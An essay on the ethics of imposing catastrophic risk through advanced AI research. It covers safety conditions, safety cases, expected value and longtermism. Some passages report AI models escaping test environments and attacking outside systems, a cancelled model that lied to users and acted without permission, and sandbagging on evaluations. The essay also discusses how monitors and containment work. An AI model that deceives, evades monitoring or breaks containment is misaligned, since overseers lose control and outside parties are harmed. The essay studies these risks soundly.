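# The ethics of risk in research on advanced AI

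## What is being decided, and the terms needed

The ethics of risk concerns when it is permissible to expose people to possible harm. Its familiar cases are nuclear reactors, new chemicals and road traffic. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Research on it is a newer and more extreme case, because a number of researchers, and some heads of the companies doing it, believe it carries a real chance of ending human life or permanently ending human control over the future. The companies already attach technical conditions to their work, such as tests that a model must pass before release. The dispute is over whether meeting such conditions is enough to justify taking the chance and, if not, what else would have to be true.

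In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes a passenger riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has started to lift, and the impatient driver offers to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% probability of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Häggström takes it as obvious that a sane passenger would decline. He then turns to Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, who in August 2025 had to decide whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Altman had to weigh the benefit of a useful product for many millions of customers against a chance that the AI would be able and inclined to seize control from people, and perhaps to kill them all.

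Häggström names three differences between the cases. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for the risk of releasing an AI model. The stakes are also larger with AI, since a model might do far more good than saving five minutes, and eight billion lives are at risk rather than four. Finally, the driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives he may be risking.

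Häggström judges that all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver. That seems right about the failure to ask, but it is less clear about the unknown probability and the larger stakes. An unknown probability may turn out to be lower than 1% as well as higher, and it counts towards restraint only for someone who already thinks that ignorance about a deadly danger is a reason to hold back. The stakes are larger on both sides, which leaves the balance open. Nobody dies from losing five minutes, whereas people do die of diseases that advanced AI might help to cure.

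### The stages at which risk arises

Releasing a model to the public is the last of several decisions a company makes. The company first trains the model and then holds its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Next, staff use the model inside the company, often to help with further AI research. Staff and sometimes outside evaluators then test it for dangerous abilities before the public gets access. In practice, internal use and testing overlap.

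*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, argues against looking at release alone. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still on the company's own computers. Testing just before release therefore suits it less well than it suits a car or a toy, where the main danger is to the customer. Thieves may copy the model's weights, even after training has stopped. In this respect training is harder to undo than release, because a company can withdraw a model from public service, but the weights can be stolen for as long as the company keeps them. Employees may also misuse a model in secret. The model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company, and METR adds that this could happen even during training.

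Häggström points out that testing can itself be dangerous, because testers need access to the model and a highly manipulative model could manipulate them. To test safely, the company would already need to know what the test is meant to find out. His historical precedent is also a test, the first nuclear detonation in July 1945. Beforehand, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and judged ignition very unlikely, but they still called further work highly desirable at the end of their report, dated 1946. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but Häggström's point is that the people in charge did not know this at the time.

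Events in the summer of 2026 gave some support to these worries. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, during which the company saw failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing, and that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from the same month, acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally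 grow as the models become more capable. These incidents are good evidence that a model can do things its developers did not want before it is released, and that pre-release evaluations can miss the problem. They are little help in estimating the probability of a catastrophe for everyone.

Formal procedures only partly cover the earlier stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's assessment of the gravest risks to models it has released, but only in some cases to models in internal use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on release. Outsiders therefore cannot object to most decisions about internal use, because they do not know that anyone is making them.

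### What would count as the catastrophe

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) distinguishes "technical AI", which automates particular tasks, from work that aims at a generally intelligent agent. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field. "Advanced AI" covers both. Most arguments about catastrophe concern systems at the upper end of this range, so some may object that they don't apply to the next product. Häggström answers that nobody knows in advance which model will be the first with truly dangerous powers, so a careful developer should assume that it is the one they are developing.

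An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes under this heading:

- extinction, in which no human being remains alive;
- an irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never regain the capacities that a viable civilisation needs;
- permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on in comfort but have lost for good any real influence over where civilisation goes.

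A disaster that killed billions would be none of these if the survivors kept both the means to recover and a say in their future. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask anyone who predicts an existential catastrophe to describe the damage and also explain why people could not interrupt the process, live through it or rebuild afterwards.

The permanence of an existential catastrophe matters to the ethics as well as to the forecast, because engineers usually make a technology safe partly by learning from its accidents. Sven Ove Hansson's *Risk* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) gives the example of car airbags. Before airbags were introduced widely around 1990, engineers tested them on dummies of many weights, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers could reduce the injuries only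 by studying real accidents. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be able to make that kind of correction or compensate the victims.

### Risk, uncertainty and expected value

The word "risk" has several meanings, and people who argue about AI often use different ones without noticing. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists the five most common. A risk may be an unwanted event that may or may not happen, such as lung cancer, the cause of such an event, such as smoking, or the event's probability. It may also be the statistical expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity, commonly the number of deaths. In the phrase "decision under risk", it means that the decision-maker knows the probabilities.

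The most damaging confusion is between probability and expectation value. A one-in-a-million chance that a model kills everyone is a tiny probability, but multiplying it by eight billion people, as Häggström does, gives 8,000 expected deaths. Both descriptions are correct, but the second makes the model look much more dangerous.

Expected value extends the sum from harms to all outcomes, good and bad. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the four people in the taxi each have 40 years left to live. Jumping the bridge gives them a 99% chance of saving a combined 20 minutes and a 1% chance of losing a combined 160 years. The expected gain is just under 20 minutes and the expected loss is 1.6 years, or about 840,000 minutes, so the jump is a very bad choice even though it would almost certainly succeed.

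The taxi calculation works because the example supplies the 1%. Decision theorists speak of a decision under uncertainty when the probabilities are missing or only partly available, as when a forecaster can say only that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that, strictly speaking, almost every real decision is of this sort, and that treating one as a decision under risk means choosing to simplify it. That choice is sensible for a machine part with a long and well-documented record of failures, but much less so for a new type of part, and superintelligence has no record at all.

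Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. In Hansson's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person throws a brick from a high building at somebody below, and another throws one without first making sure that nobody is there. A calculation of probabilities does not obviously capture the moral difference between them. The careless thrower does wrong even if the brick lands on empty pavement. This bears on a common defence of the AI companies, that no model released so far has caused a disaster on the scale of a whole society. Häggström grants that none has, but this by itself does not establish that the companies were entitled to take the chance.

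### What a safety condition leaves open

A safety condition is a technical requirement that a developer must meet before a training run, test or release goes ahead. Many are capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability in a model that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. A developer may also have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

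Every such condition depends on what probability of failure is tolerable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the companies' policies as protocols for keeping risk at "an acceptable level". Neither phrase contains a number. Engineers might establish that a containment system fails once in ten thousand trials, but further trials could not establish whether that rate is good enough when a failure might kill everyone. Capability thresholds make this omission easy to overlook. As Ziosi and colleagues observe, they use what a model can do as a proxy for how likely and how severe the harm would be, so a company can apply one faithfully without stating what chance of catastrophe it would accept.

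A condition also leaves open who bears the risk, since a failure rate is the same whoever the victims would be. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts dangers that individuals more or less choose, such as a fatty diet, with societal ones that others tend to impose on them, such as a liquefied natural gas plant. An existential catastrophe from AI is societal in the widest sense, since it would fall on people who never used the product or stood to profit from it.

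Another question is who may decide. In American aviation, a government regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers have to meet it. AI companies have largely written their own conditions and judged for themselves whether they meet them. Some now want this to change. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States. Such a law would give the decision to a legislature or a regulator, which would then face the same question of what probability is tolerable.

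### Five views, and the word "rare"

There are five competing views on how to fill these gaps. Some people think research is responsible as long as it meets strict enough technical safety conditions. Others multiply the probability of catastrophe by everything that would be lost, and would permit the research only if the expected gains are larger. Defenders of precaution argue that a serious danger calls for protective action before anyone has proved it, and that developers must show their work is safe. A fourth group objects to risking people's lives unless they consent and get a fair share of the benefits. Opponents of all such caution argue that people are already dying of things advanced AI might prevent, so delay causes more deaths than it avoids.

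All five concern a possible catastrophe, but people disagree about whether it is rare. If the chance that GPT-5 would end civilisation had been 10⁻³⁰, Häggström would not have objected on that ground, because he thinks anyone who crosses a street runs a greater risk of setting off a global disaster. But his own estimate of the present danger is in double-digit percentages, and he reports that Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, put it at 10 to 25% in 2023. A 10% chance would be ten times the one the taxi driver proposed. Häggström's and Amodei's estimates are personal judgements made under uncertainty, and other people contest them.

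## The view that technical safety conditions are enough

Some people argue that responsible research should rest on what developers can test. A company can test whether a new model can help a beginner make a biological weapon and whether its filters block that help, but nobody can calculate the probability that the model will end human life. In their view, developers should work out which abilities would make a model dangerous, test for them, and go no further until suitable safeguards are working.

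*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, presents the idea in its simplest form. A developer commits in advance that if a model has capability X, the developer will delay deployment or development until protective measures Y are in place. People can support such a commitment without agreeing on whether AI will soon be dangerous. A sceptic who expects no model to reach the threshold gives up little by accepting it, while someone more worried gains protection in case one does. The commitment also does not restrict research on weaker models, which matters to people who hope such research will lead to new medicines.

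The other main argument is that people learn to make a technology safe by building it and correcting it in steps. Airbag engineers could not foresee every injury, and OpenAI likewise argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. When its long-running model misbehaved during limited internal use, the company added safeguards and replayed a small set of those situations. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is limited, because OpenAI assessed its own safeguards on a few cases, but the company could not have gathered it without running the model.

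Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe, so learning from early failures works only if those failures are small and weaker models have the same faults as stronger ones. The Carnegie primer presents if-then commitments as a way to reduce risk and discusses their limitations. This is a more modest claim than saying the commitments are enough to make the research permissible.

### From a named danger to a decision

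The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a good example of how a company turns these ideas into a procedure. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but in November the company was still sorting its models by the same levels.

The company begins by naming a danger. The first version of the framework, from 2023, covered four areas, according to Häggström: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's autonomy. By November 2026, OpenAI was rating its models in areas that included AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

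OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. It commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Critical threshold therefore covers some of the earlier stages that a release test would miss.

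Staff then evaluate the model. METR compared several developers' policies and found that they call for tests designed to reveal everything a model can do, because a less thorough test could miss that the model has passed a threshold. Developers typically run these tests during training and both before and after deployment.

If the model has reached a threshold, an internal group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards it needs. The company's top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

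Reaching a threshold does not normally end a project. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, OpenAI released two models in November 2026 that had reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also the company's first public model to reach High for self-improvement. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests. A defender of the procedure would say that it worked as intended, because OpenAI strengthened its protections as its models became more capable. Whether those protections were strong enough depends on the meaning of "sufficiently minimized", which OpenAI's leaders decide.

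### How a safety case works

A company can use a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but it needs a safety case to show that they are good enough. In a safety case, the company argues from test results and records that the system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) ties this claim to a particular way of deploying the model. A company might be able to defend offering a model through its own servers, where it can watch how people use it, but not publishing the weights for anyone to copy.

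A developer may argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a particular harm, because safeguards would prevent the harm even if it had the ability, or because it is unlikely to attempt it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call these inability, control and alignment arguments. Inability arguments are the most straightforward, since a model that cannot do something dangerous is safe in that respect, whatever its goals and however poor its containment. But they no longer apply once models become capable enough. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, so it can hardly argue that the model lacks dangerous cyber abilities and has to rely on control or alignment arguments instead.

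OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexities emerge at each level of capability.

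A company that wants to continue such a run might claim that the model will not cause serious harm outside the company during the run. Following OpenAI's guidelines, it would argue that its training methods make the model unlikely to attempt harm, that containment would stop an attempt, and that monitoring would alert staff in time to halt the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes measures that could supply the evidence. Staff would review the training data, testers would try repeatedly to break the containment, and the company would keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions.

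Other people then look for faults in the argument. The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that someone from another team writes a dissent giving an independent view of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The run also stops automatically if staff fail to acknowledge a priority alert in time. If someone discovers a new weakness that could invalidate the safety case, the company must start a plan for pausing all affected runs.

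This is a considerable advance on a bare threshold, because the company has to write down its reasons for believing that it is safe and let colleagues challenge them. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He distrusts listing risks one by one, and he would count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if the safeguards stopped it.

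### What developers have committed themselves to

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the AI safety organisation SaferAI published a detailed assessment of the frameworks of twelve developers. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave quotations and reasons for every score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

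| Area of risk management | Median score | Score if a company copied its peers' best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding the dangers) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation (including risk tolerance) | 17% | 39% |

The companies scored worst on defining their risk tolerance, with every company below 25%. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state the most risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, but the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. A company that states no limit still sets one in effect through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot examine that limit or notice if the company later loosens it.

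Someone who thinks technical conditions are enough can reply that if nobody can calculate the probability of catastrophe, a numerical limit would be false precision, and marking a company down for not having one assumes the point in dispute. That is a fair answer to the demand for a number, but Stelling and colleagues would also have credited qualitative conditions that somebody could check, and the companies were weak on those too. Most scored near zero on plans to look for dangers that nobody has yet identified. On loss of control over AI, the danger behind most fears of extinction, the companies tended to describe research directions instead of safeguards. These are failures even by the standards of this view, which requires conditions that people can test.

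The scores are imprecise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involved subjective judgement, and one of them led the earlier work that supplied the benchmark. They assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less in practice than it commits to on paper. The scores also predate OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases. The wording of the documents still matters, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Most companies say only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". It would be hard to prove that a company had violated such a commitment. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, and some have weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation.

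### Three objections to evaluations

Thresholds and safety cases both depend on evaluations, and Häggström thinks that current evaluations do not work. His first objection is that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation a model will encounter in use. He notes that people kept discovering new abilities in such models for many months after the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a standard statistical result. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day in a product that people use a million times a day. Even this limited assurance assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which Häggström denies.

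OpenAI accepts that testing is finite and says developers should follow it with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause. This works for failures that staff can notice and reverse. David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and left the company in autumn 2026, thinks this approach is no longer good enough. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports his argument that AI companies need to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that an ordinary human error cannot lead to disaster. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's criticism is serious, but someone who thinks technical conditions are enough could accept all of it and ask for stricter ones.

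Häggström's second, more fundamental objection is that a model able to recognise a test may hide its abilities, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Testers can then trust their results only if they already know that the model is not deceiving them, which makes the procedure circular. He points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework listed sandbagging among the capabilities the company still hoped to develop tests for. Deception would also make the statistics unreliable, since a model that behaves well only when tested could pass any number of tests and be no safer in use.

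Developers reply that they do not have to rely on a model's behaviour alone. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and monitors can search it for signs of bad intent. OpenAI's guidelines call on developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels of such recognition that would block further progress. The guidelines also recommend that automated graders not see the written reasoning, so that training does not teach a model to disguise it.

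In November 2026 OpenAI also signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for evidence that models could covertly work against their developers, and will examine whether the models' reasoning would reveal this. Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The blogger thinks the assessors are a good choice but that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

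These checks weaken the charge of circularity because they give testers evidence beyond the model's performance on the test. But they depend on the model's reasoning staying readable. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor, the best reply to Häggström's second objection will get weaker as models become more dangerous.

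His third objection is that a manipulative model could endanger its testers. OpenAI responds by treating testing as a stage with its own safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. During training, when the company is least sure of a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that when an alert suggests a serious violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing required for the activity it covers. These measures address a model that tries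 to escape over a network, but they do less to protect testers from manipulation, Häggström's own example, because somebody still has to read what the model writes.

### Tests that reached outside systems

Testing an AI model can also endanger people who have nothing to do with the research, even before the model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems behaved in unwanted ways without being instructed to. In some, they hacked or tried to breach outside organisations' systems, including websites of US government agencies. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their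 own models also escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems.

Defenders of technical conditions can answer that the conditions were too weak and that the companies have since strengthened them. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. In August it reported that a significant number of its Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold until their computing environments met a stricter security standard. Help Net Security describes substantial engineering work and significant costs and delays to research, which a company would not accept unless it took its conditions seriously.

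But the company tightened them only after outsiders had been attacked. According to Frenkel and colleagues, two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The account rests largely on employees who spoke anonymously, although the reporters saw some of the messages. If it is right, the company knew enough to set a better condition but chose not to, and better tests would not have corrected that choice.

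### The release that OpenAI stopped

A safety condition stopped a release in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

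The decision is good evidence that test results can stop a scheduled release, even in fierce competition. It is weaker evidence that they would do so against a company's own interest. Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users, so safety and commercial interest both favored cancelling. Jain also judged the model only against the previous one, which can show that the new model is worse but not that the earlier one was safe enough.

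OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after a brief pause in which it cut off their internet access. OpenAI says that it now uses safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Supporters of if-then commitments would accept a delay this short if the company had corrected the faults, because they want development to wait for safeguards, not to end.

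### The judgement that tests cannot supply

Even if a developer's tests are thorough, its model is not deceiving anyone, and its safety case has survived determined dissent, some chance of disaster will remain. To go ahead, the developer must make a moral judgement that this chance is worth imposing on everyone whom a disaster would harm.

If a model plainly lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, the remaining risk is so small that people with very different moral views would accept it. Technical conditions are enough in such a case, at least for catastrophic risk. The position is harder to defend once developers have to rely on control and alignment arguments, since these leave a risk that a reasonable person might refuse.

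Aircraft engineers can let their regulator decide how much risk is tolerable, but the leaders of an AI company decide this themselves. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that the risk needed further research. Häggström notes that the company released the model anyway. That decision rested on a view of how much of the uncertainty left by the evaluations other people should have to bear.

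Some of that doubt may be tolerable. The blogger thezvi accepts some expected damage from AI research if the company can easily pay for it and does. He views damage with no such limit very differently. Two leaders who can veto a training run might agree on every fact in a safety case and still vote differently, because one gives more weight to the patients a better model could help and the other to the people it could kill.

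## The view that probability should be multiplied by the stakes

The expected-value view offers a common method to leaders who agree on the facts in a safety case but weigh the possible gains and losses differently. They should work out the expected value of each option and choose the one with the highest total. If an option has *n* possible outcomes, with probabilities *p* and values *v*, its expected value is

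EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A developer who follows this rule may impose a risk of catastrophe only if the expected gains exceed the expected losses.

Under this rule, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone counts as 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström considers a lot to accept for building a single product. A 10% chance counts as 800 million expected deaths.

The rule's main attraction is that it counts every life equally, however many other people die at the same time. A regulator would hesitate to approve a product that was certain to kill 8,000 people. Defenders of expected value argue that the regulator should be no more willing to accept a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, because the expected number of deaths is the same.

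One common argument for using averages is that they come true in the long run. If a regulator makes thousands of independent decisions about roads and medicines, actual deaths will come close to expected deaths. This argument fails for extinction, which can happen only once. A better argument is a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising the expected value of some measure of utility. But the theorem does not settle what that measure should be, so it does not show that eight billion deaths are exactly eight billion times as bad as one.

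### Counting people who do not yet exist

Human extinction may be much worse than the deaths it involves, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and nearly all of civilised history might still be ahead.

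The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that 10¹⁶ future lives are possible if the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years and each lives for about a century. With that figure in place of today's population, Häggström's one-in-a-million risk comes to 10 billion expected deaths, more than the number of people now alive. Bostrom also gave much larger estimates, which assume that people settle other galaxies or live as computer simulations. With some of those, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ gives trillions of expected deaths. Häggström notes that anyone who took such calculations literally could not cross a street.

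Longtermists, who hold that effects on the distant future are among the most important, argue that when a person is born does not affect how much they matter. Most people accept this in ordinary cases. For example, it would be wrong to bury waste that will poison someone in 500 years. Extinction is different because it would leave nobody in the future to be worse off. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count morally, so the sum excludes the 10¹⁶ possible people.

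On that view, it is hard to explain why a possible person's happiness counts for nothing when their misery seems to count. If a couple knew that any child they conceived would live in constant agony, they would have a strong reason not to conceive, even though the child need never exist. One answer, given by Knutsson (2025) in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, is that relieving something bad matters more than adding something good. A driver may speed slightly to get an injured person to hospital, although this puts pedestrians at some risk, but may not speed to make a passenger's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls a gain that relieves nothing bad a "pure benefit", and creating a happy person may be one. His examples support giving happy future lives less weight than preventing suffering, but they do not show that such lives have no weight.

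Other critics accept that future people count but dispute the calculations. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists have inflated the value of preventing a catastrophe. They sometimes credit a measure with lowering the risk across the whole future when it would do so only for a limited period. They also neglect the other dangers that would remain and pay too little attention to how populations grow and shrink.

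Ignoring other dangers can change the result enormously. Suppose that every century carries a 20% chance of extinction from all causes. Humanity would then survive for only four more centuries on average. At ten billion births a century, that makes 40 billion future people, and a one-in-a-million risk would cost 40,000 expected future lives instead of 10 billion. *Summary* (Harris 2023) describes a related paper in which Thorstad uses this to challenge the astronomical value that longtermists place on reducing the risk. The more dangerous they believe the world will remain, the less surviving any one danger is worth. They can reply that the danger is temporary, and that a civilisation which gets through the arrival of advanced AI will be much safer afterwards. The huge numbers then depend on a forecast that the distant future will be safe, for which there is little evidence.

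Häggström has sympathy for longtermism but has come to regard it as an impractical detour in the case of AI. He thinks the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act. This is plainly right at the double-digit probabilities he believes in, since the expected deaths among living people would number in the hundreds of millions. Counting future people changes the conclusion mainly when the probability is very low or the benefits to living people are very large.

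### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives an economist's version of the calculation that leaves out future people from the start. It begins with the value that US government agencies place on preventing one death when they set safety rules, about $10 million. On that basis, it would be worth spending $100,000 to protect one person from a 1% chance of death. This is more than a year of American output per person, about $85,000.

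A large danger does not justify spending that has no effect, so Jones multiplies three quantities: how far the risk falls when spending rises, the size of the risk, and the value of a remaining lifetime measured in years of consumption. For a rough lower bound, he assumes that raising spending by 1% would lower the risk by 0.01% of its level, that the risk is 1%, and that the average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, which is roughly the share of national output that society should spend each year.

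Jones's full model gives larger figures. Its main case assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that possible reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The result changes a good deal when he varies one assumption at a time.

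| Assumption | Best annual spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| Value of a life $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, equal in size to the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk from 0 to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%, and in about 65% of the runs it was at least 1%. In 33.1% it was zero, because the risk was low, spending did little to reduce it, or both. If the risk in the main case were 0.1%, the best share would also be zero. So even with an entire population at stake, multiplying probabilities by stakes does not always justify action.

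In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he could not give the exact figure but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American output is more than $310 billion a year. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. He does not claim 4% was the right amount.

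The weakest part of the estimate is the effectiveness of spending. Nobody has data on how much safety a hundred billion dollars would buy, and Jones chose the range himself. It would also take time to find enough researchers who could use the money well. His calculation makes a good case for spending much more if useful work is available, but it cannot show that there is such work. It also can't be used to decide whether a company should build the model, because Jones assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI.

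### Pascal's mugging

Jones works with risks of around 1%, where few people object to multiplication in principle. The rule causes problems when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes have no limit. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon but asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway, promising to use magic powers to reward him the next day. Pascal always tries to maximise expected utility. He values 2,000 days of happy life exactly twice as much as 1,000, and sets no upper limit on how much value a reward can have.

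Suppose Pascal gives the mugger's story one chance in a quadrillion of being true. If the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days in expectation, and by his rule Pascal should give up the wallet. If Pascal becomes more sceptical, the mugger can promise more days, so anyone willing to name a large enough number can exploit the rule.

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, looks for a solution in Pascal's own remarks. Pascal would give perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance that a promise to repay ten times the contents of his wallet will be kept, but a much lower chance for a promise of 20,000 livres. If his trust falls at least as fast as the promised sum rises, bigger promises will never make the offer more attractive. This is a sensible way to treat a stranger's promises, but a large promise could still be kept, and Pascal would need a reason to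 believe that his trust should always fall fast enough.

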